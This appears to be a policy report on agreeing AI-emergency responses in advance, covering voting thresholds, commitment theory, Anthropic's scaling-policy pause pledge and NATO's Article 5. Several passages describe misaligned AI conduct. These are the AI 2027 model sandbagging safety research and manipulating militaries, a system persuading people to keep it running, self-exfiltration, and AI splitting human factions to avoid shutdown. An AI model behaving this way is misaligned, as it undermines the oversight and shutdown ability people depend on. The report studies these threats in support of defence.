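# Agreeing in Advance How to Respond to an AI Emergency: Triggers, Treaties, Hotlines and Emergency Powers

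## What makes a collective response easy to split

A collective response is action that several parties take together against a shared threat, as when allied governments answer an attack on one of them, or a legislature and a health ministry try to halt an epidemic. The parties still have their own interests, so governments have long tried to settle part of the response before anyone is under pressure. They write into a treaty or statute which event will count as the emergency and what each party will do when it happens, and they set up the communication lines and legal powers they expect to need. A choice made now that limits what the chooser can do later is called a precommitment. Its opposite is discretion, the freedom to decide the response once the event has happened.

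Some researchers want the same kind of preparation for emergencies that an AI system causes. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, compared the safety policies of frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models) with practice in nuclear safety, pandemic preparedness and infrastructure protection. The company policies focus on prevention. Mengesha argues that if prevention fails, companies, regulators and infrastructure operators have no shared vocabulary for a failure that crosses their domains, have no agreed path for escalating it, and do not know what the others would do.

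A faction here means any group on the responding side with its own interests, such as a state, party, agency or company. A response splits when factions that need to act together stop cooperating, whether because an adversary divided them or because of their own rivalries.

### The four steps

A collective response has four steps: somebody detects that something is wrong, the factions agree on what happened, they decide what to do, and they act. If any step fails, the response fails, so an adversary can choose which step to attack. Writers on AI incidents divide the process similarly. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) separates detection and verification from response, and divides response into containing the system and neutralising the threat.

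The company that runs an AI system will often see the first signs of trouble, and it has reasons not to report them. Mengesha points out that competition pushes both firms and states to hide strategically important capabilities. An adversary may be able to split the response just by prolonging that silence.

Parties can fail to agree even when they have the same data. Mengesha gives the example of a model that copies itself out of its developer's computers but then fails to improve itself. This incident falls between the categories in existing plans, so one faction could see an emergency and another a contained fault. He also cites Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg's laboratory games about climate tipping points, in which players could avert a catastrophe only if their combined contributions reached a threshold. When players did not know where the threshold was, contributions collapsed,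 even among people who understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate.

At the decision, a faction can simply refuse. Whether one refusal is enough depends on the voting rule.

Even after a unanimous decision, a faction can be slow to carry out the agreed measures, because they all affect somebody's territory or business. The measures in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) include shutting down a data centre that hosts a rogue system, tracing the hardware it runs on, checking the identity of customers who rent computing power, and running publicity campaigns that urge people not to cooperate with it. Shutdown is technically fairly simple while the system stays inside data centres, but tracing a system that has spread could be very difficult or impossible. The discussion of off switches in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that a shutdown plan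 has to specify who can authorise the action, what exactly to stop, and which essential functions will continue by other means.

### Why an AI would not have to win

A misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, would find it easier to keep people from acting together than to defeat them. People control the power supply, the buildings and the chips, so a united decision to cut off a system early would probably work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes one way to prevent that decision, in which a system far cleverer than people persuades them to leave it plugged in. How well current systems can divide people is a separate empirical question. People may also fail to act together without any system planning it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* counts it as an accidental loss of control when a society can no longer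 decide collectively to switch its systems off. It is unclear how likely any of this is. Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023, thought it was hard to be sure either that misaligned systems that seek power pose a large existential risk or that they don't.

Small forces have sometimes won by recruiting one local faction against another. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, describes the conquest of Mexico this way. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men. At the final assault on the Aztec capital two years later, he had about 1,000 Spanish troops and somewhere between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, many from cities that resented Aztec rule. After the victory, the Spanish broke their treaties and subjected their allies too. Afonso, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, also relied on local allies, against states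 with comparable weapons. Kokotajlo says that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. Smallpox was also killing people on all sides in Mexico, which makes the lesson less clear. Division alone evidently does not lose a war, since the conquerors quarrelled among themselves too, and Cortés had to beat a Spanish force that had come to arrest him. Kokotajlo guesses that the conquistadors were united in the ways that mattered.

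The fictional scenario AI 2027 shows how a response can split. Researchers at an American company, OpenBrain, suspect that their best model is sabotaging safety research. Adding noise to the model improves its work on some safety tasks, as if it had been holding back, and probes of its internal activity keep raising warnings. But the probes are known for false positives, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using the model. Its members would also lose a good deal of power by slowing down. Later, a successor model convinces the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while Chinese systems make the same argument about the United States in Beijing.

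The story is fictional and gives no evidence of how probable such events are, but the order of events is useful. The committee splits before the AI has done any serious politicking, because fear of the rival is already enough to divide it. The follow-up scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), notes that several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026, and gives OpenBrain two American competitors only a month behind it. With more factions, there are more pairs that someone could set against each other.

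Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, use a model to quantify how division weakens a movement. Two movements fight a series of battles along a line. Each divides a fixed total strength equally among its parts and loses the conflict once it has been driven back through all of them. If the opponent has s times the movement's total strength and is split into n parts, a movement split into m parts wins any one battle with probability 1/(1 + sm/n). Against an undivided opponent of equal strength, their formula gives a united movement a one-half chance of winning the whole conflict, and the same movement in five parts a one-fifth chance. Against an undivided opponent twice as strong, the chances fall to a third and a tenth.

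Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity is the best arrangement against any sufficiently strong opponent. Against a weak or badly fragmented opponent, splitting into a few more parts can help because the movement can then withstand more defeats. The opponent they model is the push to replace human workers with AI, so the result applies to a misaligned system only to the extent that "strength" means something similar in both conflicts.

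The second half of the model concerns why people who would gain from unity still decline it. A larger coalition forms only if every prospective member agrees, and joining requires an up-front sacrifice from each. A rational member agrees only if the increase in the chance of winning, multiplied by the discounted value of winning, exceeds that sacrifice. A member who thinks the effort is futile or cares little about the future will therefore refuse. An adversary can block the coalition by encouraging either attitude in a single prospective member.

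### Triggers, defaults and vetoes

A trigger is an event or finding that parties have agreed in advance will start a response. It can fire when the event has not happened (a false alarm) or fail to fire when it has (a missed alarm). Mengesha notes that false alarms erode credibility and create pressure to relax the standard, while missed alarms let harm build up unseen.

The default is whatever happens if the members reach no decision. In most bodies that means no action, so delay helps whoever opposes a response. Under a reversed default, the action goes ahead unless enough members vote to stop it. In AI 2027, the members vote six to four to keep the model running. The same votes would have shut it down if the default had been to do so unless seven of the ten voted to continue.

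The term "veto player" comes from the political scientist George Tsebelis, who defined it in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995) as an actor whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. Some veto players, such as presidents, get their position from a constitution, while others, such as the parties in a governing coalition, get it from politics. Tsebelis later showed in *Veto Players* that adding veto players, or widening the ideological distance between them, makes large changes to the status quo harder. That stability protects citizens in ordinary times but works against them in an emergency. An adversary who cannot add a veto player may still be able to widen the distance between the existing ones.

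A winning coalition is a group large enough to start the response, and a blocking coalition is one large enough to stop it. (*The topology of simple games* (2025) uses a stricter definition, in which a blocking coalition also cannot win by itself.) Suppose a body has n equal members and needs q votes to act. The smallest winning coalition has q members. The smallest blocking coalition has n − q + 1, because that leaves the other members one vote short of q. The two sizes add up to n + 1, so each extra member needed to block the response means one fewer needed to start it. Only adding members can make the body harder both to block and to rush into acting.

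### Five members and one adversary

Suppose each member of a five-member body has an independent 90% chance of recognising a real emergency, and votes accordingly. Under unanimity, the body acts only if all five recognise the emergency, which has a 59% chance of happening (0.9⁵). Under majority rule, it acts if at least three do, which has a 99% chance.

If an adversary uses argument, a bribe, a threat or a forged message to make one member always vote no, the body never acts under unanimity. Under majority rule, three of the remaining four members have to see the emergency, and the body still acts about 95% of the time.

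The adversary may also want the body to act when nothing is wrong, perhaps to discredit it or to start a fight between its members. Suppose each of five members independently has a 5% chance of wrongly seeing an emergency. If any single member can set off the response, the rule misfires 23% of the time, compared with about 0.1% if a majority is required. If the adversary controls one member, the single-member rule always misfires and the majority rule misfires about 1.4% of the time.

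| Votes needed, of five | Smallest blocking coalition | Acts in a real emergency | Same, one member turned | Acts on a false alarm | Same, one member turned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 23% | always |
| 2 | 4 | over 99.9% | 99.6% | 2.3% | 19% |
| 3 | 3 | 99% | 95% | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| 4 | 2 | 92% | 66% | 0.003% | 0.05% |
| 5 | 1 | 59% | never | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |

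Majority rule does well here partly because the numbers used favor it. With one member turned, lowering the threshold from three votes to two raises the response to real emergencies by about 5 percentage points and misfires by about 17. If real and false occasions were equally common, the two-vote rule would be better only if a missed emergency did more than about three and a half times as much harm as a false alarm. But false occasions are surely more common, and if there were a hundred for every real one, a missed emergency would have to do more than about 350 times as much harm. Some people would accept that ratio for a threat to human survival, while others would reply that a body that misfires so often will not keep its members.

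Under a unanimity rule, an adversary also needs only the weakest of the five members to give way, while under majority rule it needs three. If each member has an independent one-in-five chance of giving way to pressure, at least one gives way 67% of the time and three or more do so only 6% of the time.

Condorcet worked out the principle behind these figures in 1785. His jury theorem holds that if each voter is right more than half the time and votes independently, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the number of voters grows (*Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation*, 2020). Independence is a strong condition, but Krishna Ladha proved a version for voters whose errors are linked, which *More, better or different?* (2024) reproduces.

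The example also assumes that members have equal votes and that an outvoted member complies. Votes are often weighted. If the quota is three, and one member holds two votes while two others hold one each, the large member is a veto player because the small ones cannot reach three without it. A majority of states can also outvote the state that hosts a dangerous system and still be unable to enter its data centres. The host therefore has something close to a veto over action under any voting rule, which is one reason a better voting rule is not enough.

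### Mechanisms for each step

Most of the existing mechanisms are older than any concern about AI, and they protect different steps. Monitoring bodies handle detection by gathering and reporting the facts on which a trigger depends. Crisis hotlines help governments agree on what happened, provided the recipient can verify who sent a message (authentication). Rules of conduct at sea and notification centres also help with agreement, because they make it less likely that one side mistakes an accident or a missile test for an attack. A definition of an AI emergency that rivals could not plausibly dispute would help with both detection and agreement. Mengesha proposes a related measure, a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies file their "if-then" plans before a crisis, so that each knows how the others mean to respond.

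Several devices make a collective response harder to split. A self-executing treaty clause takes effect when its condition holds, without a new decision by the parties. Votes without amendment, which the US Congress adopted for closing military bases, prevent members from changing parts of a package. Some also reverse the default, so that the package takes effect unless members reject it. NATO's Article 5 settles part of the agreement in advance by committing the allies to treat an attack on one as an attack on all, but each ally still has discretion over its response.

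Emergency powers make it harder to block action after a decision, because the legal authority to act already exists. These powers usually have limits, such as sunset clauses, which end a power on a set date unless someone renews it. Plans and practice also matter at this stage. The criteria for judging readiness in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) include an emergency plan that covers AI, explicit arrangements for coordinating agencies, and exercises with AI scenarios since 2024.

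## Why bind a later decision: rules, discretion and escape clauses

Parties that settle a response in advance give up the chance to choose later, when they would know more. Fischer (1988) recalls that until 1977 economists who wanted governments to follow fixed rules had no good reply to this objection, because a government with full discretion seemed able to adopt any policy a rule could require, and to choose differently if that was better. The 1977 reply was about taxes and inflation, but it applies to any promise that is valuable because other people act on it.

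### How the best plan stops being the best

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) describes a government that does worse by choosing the best action at each moment than by following a good rule, even though it shares the public's aims and knows the size and timing of its actions' effects. This happens because people act on what they expect the government to do. Economists call the problem time inconsistency, because the plan that is best in advance stops being best once others have relied on it.

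One of their examples is a flood plain where society would be better off if nobody built houses. If people knew that the government would never build dams there, they would live elsewhere. But once the houses exist, the government's best choice is to protect them. People foresee this and build, and the army's engineers then put up the dams. The government's choice is sensible at that point, but society ends up worse off than if nobody had built. Patents raise the same difficulty. Once an invention exists, letting everyone copy it would be most efficient, but inventors who expected that would invent less. Hardly anyone proposes to decide patent protection afresh for each finished invention.

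The argument can be made with two periods. What people do in the first period depends on the policy they expect in the second. A planner who sets the whole plan at the start considers both the direct effect of the second-period policy and its effect on people's earlier behaviour. By the second period that behaviour is fixed, so a planner who is free to choose again considers only the direct effect. The two calculations agree only if the expected policy did not affect people's earlier behaviour, or if that behaviour did not affect welfare. Kydland and Prescott stress that the loss from choosing again arises even when each decision takes the whole future into account.

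### Inflation, cheating and reputation

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, put the problem into a single cost function. A central bank, which controls a country's money, chooses inflation π. People have already formed an expectation of inflation, πᵉ, and the cost to society is

z = (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ), with a and b positive.

The first term is the harm from inflation, which rises faster than inflation does. The second is the benefit of unexpected inflation, which can lower unemployment for a while and shrinks the real value of government debt. Barro and Gordon note that American public debt was about $1 trillion in 1981, so one percentage point of surprise inflation reduced its real value by about $10 billion.

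A bank with discretion takes people's expectations as given and does best by setting inflation at b/a. People can work that out and expect b/a, so the inflation surprises nobody and society bears a cost of b²/2a with no benefit. If a rule binds the bank to zero inflation, the cost is zero. If people expect zero and the bank then cheats, the cost is −b²/2a, a net gain and the best result of the three. But this requires fooling people, and the bank cannot keep doing that once they understand its incentives.

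A central bank that cares about its reputation may keep to a rule even if no law requires it. Suppose that after each breach people expect the discretionary inflation rate for one period and then trust the bank again. By cheating on a zero-inflation rule, the bank gains b²/2a now and loses the same amount next period. It multiplies next period's loss by a discount factor q, which is below one, so it cheats. Reputation can support only a weaker rule, with inflation of (b/a)(1 − q)/(1 + q). When q is 0.9, that is about a twentieth of the discretionary rate. As q falls towards zero, inflation under the rule rises towards the discretionary rate.

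### A promised halt

The same logic applies to a promise to stop. Suppose an AI developer promises to halt training if its system shows a particular dangerous capability. Rivals who believe the promise feel less pressure to race, and their restraint is worth 10 to the developer. Halting sets the developer back 6. By the time the halt falls due, the rivals have already held back, so the developer ends up with 10 if it carries on and 4 if it halts. With discretion, it carries on. The rivals expect this and never hold back, so the developer ends up with 0. If a rule it cannot break requires the halt, the rivals believe the promise and the developer ends up with 4.

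| Situation | Do rivals hold back? | Does the halt happen? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals believe the promise and the developer breaks it | yes | no | 10 |
| A binding rule | yes | yes | 4 |
| Discretion, which rivals foresee | no | no | 0 |
| A binding rule that leaves rivals unmoved | no | yes | −6 |

The last row shows the danger of binding oneself alone. If a developer's promise to halt does not change what others do, the developer bears the losses from halting and gets nothing in return.

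A promise can also be partly credible. *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Schaumburg and Tambalotti, 2003) models a policymaker who makes the best plan and then, with a fixed probability, gives in to the temptation to abandon it. If the developer keeps its word half the time, and the rivals know this and hold back half as much, the promise is worth 2.

Reputation can enforce the halt only if the developer cares enough about later rounds. Breaking the promise saves it 6 once, but if rivals never believe it again, it loses 4 in every later round. When each round counts q times as much as the one before, keeping the promise is worthwhile only if 4q/(1 − q) is at least 6, which means q is at least 0.6. A halt in an AI emergency may be needed only once, and a developer who thinks it is about to win or lose the whole race has little reason to care about later rounds,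 so reputation is weakest in the cases that matter most here.

### Making a promise hard to break

The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people can make such promises believable. In one example from *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), a house is worth $20,000 to one buyer and $16,000 to anybody else. The seller knows this and can hold out for nearly $20,000. So the buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000. Including the lost bet, any higher price would now cost him more than the house is worth to him, so a seller who has heard about the bet should accept $16,000.

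In Schelling's account, a negotiator can also stake a reputation in public or send an agent who has no authority to give way, and parties can divide a large promise into small steps, so that anyone who cheats on one step puts all the later ones at risk. Dividing the promise partly solves the problem of a halt that falls due only once. All these devices require the other side to learn of the commitment in time. They are also risky, because if both sides bind themselves to incompatible positions, neither can back down.

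Mengesha's proposed registry of if-then plans includes something close to Schelling's bet, in which companies would post bonds or take out insurance that they would forfeit if they failed to act once their declared triggers were met. In the example, any bond above 6 would make halting the better choice. But someone must have the power to collect, and no authority has that power over states. A legislature can usually repeal its own law. Some treaties try to get around this with snapback clauses, which restore penalties without a new vote.

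Central banks are the best-studied application of the theory. Kenneth Rogoff proposed in 1985 that a government should hand monetary policy to a banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does, and many countries have since made their central banks independent. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers (1993) compared sixteen rich countries between 1955 and 1988. Those with more independent banks had lower inflation, and their growth and unemployment were no worse.

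The correlation between central bank independence and low inflation is weaker support for delegation than it looks. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti (1992) found it among industrial countries but not among developing ones, where the legal text was a poor guide and how often governors lost their jobs predicted inflation better. Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that countries with a strong financial sector opposed to inflation tend to have both low inflation and an independent bank, so the law might do little by itself. The theory also predicts that an independent bank, if people believe it, should be able to bring inflation down with less unemployment, but Posen found no sign of this. Bennett McCallum objected in 1995 that delegation only moves the problem, because the government that appoints a strict banker can later be tempted to overrule him. The evidence fits the view that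 delegation works where a lasting political majority already wants it to, which gives only modest support to the hope that a legal text alone will hold in an emergency.

### Discretion and the price of an exception

No rule can list every shock in advance. Even Kydland and Prescott, who suggested that Congress might delay changes to its fiscal and monetary rules by two years, wanted rules that were hard to change "in all but emergency situations". The case for discretion is therefore strongest in emergencies, the subject of this report. Orphanides (1999), using a model with the same inconsistency problem, found that when discretion brings useful flexibility, a rule is best only under certain circumstances. Waiting also has some value, since a party that keeps its discretion today can adopt a rule later.

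Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, studied governments that promise to hold their currency at a set value. A government loses more by breaking a stronger promise, and the paper gives this as a key reason why governments avoid making them. States negotiating an AI trigger will probably be reluctant for the same reason, and the weaker commitments they prefer will reassure their rivals less.

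An escape clause is a compromise that permits departure from a rule, usually with a penalty. *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Lohmann, 1992) models a policymaker who appoints a strict central banker, as Rogoff suggested. This lowers average inflation, but the banker reacts too little when production suddenly drops. The policymaker therefore keeps the power to dismiss the banker, with a penalty for using it. The penalty is large enough that ordinary shocks do not justify a dismissal. An extreme shock would justify one, and the banker, who knows this, gives way.

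The promised halt can also have an escape clause. Suppose halting costs 6 nine times out of ten, but one time in ten it costs 30, perhaps because hospitals have come to depend on the system. A strict rule then costs 8.4 on average, which leaves a gain of 1.6. If the developer may instead skip the halt by paying a penalty of 7, it halts in ordinary cases and pays in the extreme one. Rivals know that it will halt only nine times in ten, so their restraint is worth 9. The average cost is 6.1 and the gain is 2.9. The penalty has to fall between 6 and 30, because below 6 the developer would never halt and no rival would believe its promise, and above 30 it would never use the clause.

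By this calculation, the best penalty is just above the ordinary cost of halting, but it ignores adversaries. Someone who wants to prevent the halt only has to convince the developer that stopping will cost more than the penalty. If the penalty is 7, making a cost of 6 look like 8 is enough. If the penalty is 15, the adversary has to make the halt look two and a half times as costly as it is. The higher penalty gives more protection against this deception but lowers the average gain from 2.9 to 2.1.

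### A change of mind and a turned member

Time inconsistency can lead a decision-maker to break a promise even when it faces no enemy and no internal dispute. Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that Kydland and Prescott's result, surprisingly, holds even in a society of identical households. An outsider can cause a different problem by using a bribe or a forged message to turn a member of a group who would not otherwise have changed their mind. The other members still want to carry out the plan but cannot do it without that member. Writers who recommend "binding ourselves in advance" often have both problems in mind, but the remedies only partly overlap.

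Binding helps against an outsider when it removes the later vote. If five governments have agreed that a response starts once a monitoring body reports the trigger, an adversary who wins over one of them cannot block the response through that member's vote. Penalties also help, because a bribe must then exceed what the bribed member would forfeit, but only if the defecting member pays the whole penalty itself. If all five share a penalty of 8, each loses 1.6, and a bribe of 2 is enough.

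Other ways to stop decision-makers from changing their minds either don't help against an outside adversary or make things worse. Appointing a strict central banker protects the public from a government tempted to abandon its policy, but a similar appointment for AI emergencies would leave an adversary with only one person to win over. Under a fixed rule, an adversary knows which finding it has to prevent, so it will pressure whoever certifies that the trigger has been met instead of those who vote. The host state also keeps its near-veto over shutting down its data centres. If a small group can amend the rule, an adversary can try to influence that group.

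Majority voting protects a body against one compromised member, but if all the members want to avoid the burden of a halt that is due, they will vote unanimously to skip it.

### AI developers' promises to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It set out levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still called this "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The pledge tied a response to a trigger, so that work would stop if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready.

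Anthropic's policy had an escape clause from the start. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, the first version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version was a good deal broader. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection, and it would then press the US government to regulate. Other companies wrote similar clauses. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that it said so publicly and stayed more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind warned in its framework of February 2025 that its adoption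 of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Mengesha accepts that Anthropic's clause is conditional and open in the way he recommends, but points out that it only relaxes a commitment.

Anthropic dropped the pause pledge in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, citing a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer stopped while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic feared the outcome in the last row of the example's table, where it bears the losses from a halt that influences no other developer. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told *TIME* unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing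 ahead".

The fear is reasonable, but the pledge had influenced others. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic, and note that the frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Copying a framework is much easier than slowing down, so this doesn't show that rivals would have matched a pause. It does show that people relied on the promise before the company withdrew it, in the order the theory describes.

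People disagree about how binding the old promise was. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said so, though he grants that readers could easily get a "binding ourselves to the mast" impression. A commenter on the post quoted an earlier promise to delay development "if needed" and thought it would be odd to read it as making an exception if rivals did not delay. Williams and Freund had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause. Outsiders who doubt a pause are like the rivals in the example, who foresee discretion and give the promise no weight.

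They also report a side effect that the simple model leaves out. The company had an incentive not to declare that a threshold had been reached, because doing so would have brought very costly safeguards or a pause. Attaching a harsh response to a trigger can lead to missed alarms if the party that would be hurt by the response also decides whether the trigger has been met. Williams and Freund conclude, after some initial dismay, that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment nobody would keep. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own pledges.

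Anthropic needed no outside consent to change the policy. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees meant to represent the public interest. Anthropic did lose trust over the revision, but nobody had fixed that penalty beforehand. Lohmann's clause works because everyone knows in advance what the penalty for departing from the rule will be.

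Some promises to delay remain in an appendix, and they depend on competitors. They concern "highly capable" models, which could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams in fields that matter for international security.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
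| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed the competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay until it does |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a better safeguard at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

In the appendix, Anthropic does not promise to delay when a careless competitor is close behind, the situation the fictional OpenBrain faces in AI 2027. Anthropic has since revised the policy several times. Version 3.2, in April, gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective in July, keeps the appendix on competitors.

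Such conditions make sense between rivals who can reliably observe each other's progress and safeguards, but Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in and will have to use its judgement. An adversary could therefore prevent a delay without arguing against safety, by exaggerating a competitor's progress or casting doubt on its safeguards, because the promise to delay would then lapse under its own terms.

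## NATO's Article 5 and the case for leaving the response open

Anthropic decides for itself when its promise to delay applies. The members of NATO, the military alliance that twelve North American and European states founded in 1949, kept similar discretion over a more serious promise. Under Article 5 of their treaty, an armed attack on one member in Europe or North America "shall be considered an attack against them all". Every other member must then help at once by taking "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force".

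Article 5 requires the allies to treat an attack on one of them, such as Estonia, as an attack on all, and obliges each ally to help. It leaves open how much help each one gives and whether that help is military.

The trigger is also fairly loose. According to NATO's *Collective defence and Article 5*, the duty arises when an ally has suffered an armed attack and asks for help or consents to it. The treaty sets no procedure for deciding whether an armed attack has happened. Allies judge that case by case, and they have said that a serious cyberattack may count. CEPA's *NATO's response to aggression* describes the allies as voting on the question, but NATO's guide allows each of them to decide alone. If a vote were necessary, one ally could block everyone's help. On NATO's reading, one ally can block only a joint declaration or operation, which requires consensus in the Council of ambassadors,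 and the others remain free to act.

### How the Senate got its wording

The Europeans wanted something firmer. In March 1948 Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had signed the Brussels Treaty, promising one another "all the military and other aid and assistance in their power". Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, wanted American backing for such a pact. American Heritage's *NATO's nativity* recounts that George Marshall, the American secretary of state, liked the idea but could hardly guarantee support in an election year, with a Senate eager to regain the foreign policy role it had lost during the war.

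In a recollection published by ADST, an oral-history association for American diplomats, a State Department negotiator traces the proposal to the Rio Treaty of 1947 between the states of the Western Hemisphere. Senators Arthur Vandenberg and Tom Connally had helped to negotiate that treaty. It also treated an attack on one member as an attack on all, but no member had to use armed force without its own consent.

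By February 1949 the wording of Article 5 was the main difficulty, and Dean Acheson, Marshall's successor, took the drafts to the two senators. On 5 February Vandenberg asked for a version without the words "forthwith", "military" and "as may be necessary", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1949). Nine days later, according to another State Department memorandum, both men insisted that there was "no obligation, moral or otherwise, to go to war". But President Truman wanted to propose the draft that mentioned armed force, and would consider a fallback only "after a stout fight", as Acheson recorded in *Memorandum of Conversation with the President* (1949).

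The final text was a compromise that kept "forthwith" and "armed force" but changed "as may be necessary" to "as it deems necessary". Under the earlier phrase, an ally could have complained that another's help fell short of what the situation required, but the final wording leaves each ally to judge its own contribution. American Heritage points out that "including" armed force did not make it mandatory.

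Article 11 gave the senators a second safeguard by having the parties carry out the treaty "in accordance with their respective constitutional processes". In some countries parliament has to approve sending troops abroad, so it can veto its own country's military contribution, though not anyone else's. The Congressional Research Service's *NATO* lists this safeguard among the Senate's conditions, along with a serious defence effort by the allies and a clear American national interest. The Senate approved the treaty that July by 82 votes to 13.

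### Abandonment and entrapment

The political scientist Glenn Snyder gave the dispute its standard vocabulary in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984). A state in an alliance fears abandonment, in which its allies fail to come when it needs them, and entrapment, in which an ally drags it into a fight over interests it doesn't share. Reducing one risk tends to increase the other. A firm promise reassures the ally and may deter the enemy, but it can also make the ally reckless. A vague promise restrains the ally, but both the ally and the enemy may doubt it. In 1949 the exposed Europeans mostly feared abandonment, while the senators mostly feared entrapment.

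The historical record suggests that both fears are somewhat exaggerated. Brett Ashley Leeds, Andrew Long and Sara McLaughlin Mitchell (2000) found that when wars tested the specific terms of alliances between 1816 and 1944, states honoured them about three-quarters of the time. Alliances may be more reliable than that figure suggests, since attackers prefer victims whose allies look unreliable. Michael Beckley (2015) found at most five possible cases of entanglement in American conflicts from 1948 to 2010, all debatable. But his finding is weak evidence that automatic promises would be safe, because the United States had mostly avoided making them.

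The outbreak of war in 1914 is the usual example of the danger of automatic help. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July, Russia mobilised in Serbia's support, and Germany, Austria's ally, declared war on Russia and then on France, Russia's ally. Germany's war plan required it to defeat France before Russia could assemble its army, so Germany responded to Russia's mobilisation by invading Belgium in the west. When the Kaiser asked on 1 August to send the army only east, his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, answered that nobody could improvise the deployment of millions of men. The title of A. J. P. Taylor's *War by Timetable* (1969) refers to this kind of rigid planning.

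Many historians reject this view. Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that Germany's leaders were willing to have the war. Marc Trachtenberg argued in 1990 that statesmen in Berlin and St Petersburg understood that mobilisation meant war and chose it anyway. The treaties did not work automatically either. Italy, allied to Germany and Austria-Hungary, declared Austria the aggressor and stayed out, while Britain, which had no treaty duty to fight for France, entered the war after Germany invaded Belgium. Some historians blame the vagueness of Britain's position, because a plain promise to France might have deterred Germany. Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, held back partly because he feared that such a promise would embolden France and Russia, the trade-off Snyder described.

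The outbreak of war in 1914 is better evidence against rigid war plans than against firm treaties. The plans were dangerous because they were very hard to stop once begun, and because each side's mobilisation provoked the other's. Pausing AI training has neither problem, at least if the pause is short and rivals don't see it as a threat, so 1914 is a poor argument against automatic pauses.

### What stands in for an automatic clause

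Allies who refuse to promise a particular response can still make it harder for themselves to do nothing. The main method is to station troops where an attack would hit them. The United States had only small forces in Europe in 1949, and the Congressional Research Service considers their later role and size key to making Article 5 viable. After the Korean War began, the Senate endorsed sending four more divisions to Europe. About 80,000 American troops are usually in Europe today, although ABC News' *Russian missile incident in Poland poses a new challenge to NATO* (2026) reports that the Trump administration intends to cut the number. Multinational land forces are also present in eight countries from Estonia to Bulgaria.

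Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that the Western garrison in Berlin could deter a Soviet attack it could not have held off, because the deaths of its soldiers would have made it very difficult for the home governments to stay out. Dan Reiter and Paul Poast (2021) doubt that small forces deter attacks this way. An attacker may be able to seize its objective before reinforcements come, and losing soldiers does not always lead a government to fight. They think troops deter mainly when there are enough of them to affect the battle.

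Joint planning also helps. NATO has a permanent military command under an American general, the Supreme Allied Commander Europe, whose staff assigns national forces to defend particular areas. A government that withheld its forces in a crisis would leave an obvious gap.

Air defence is the closest NATO comes to an automatic response, because a cruise missile crosses a border too fast for 32 governments to confer. On 20 November 2026, several objects entered Poland during a Russian attack on Ukraine. *Επικίνδυνη κλιμάκωση*, in the Greek outlet Proto Thema, reports that two Polish and two Swedish fighters took off under orders from NATO's air operations centre at Uedem in Germany, which permitted them to fire only if they first identified the target. One Swedish pilot went to intercept what was probably a Russian Kh-101 cruise missile. Although the allies had settled the decision beforehand,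 he held his fire because he could not confirm the target by eye or with his instruments in very bad weather.

### The one invocation

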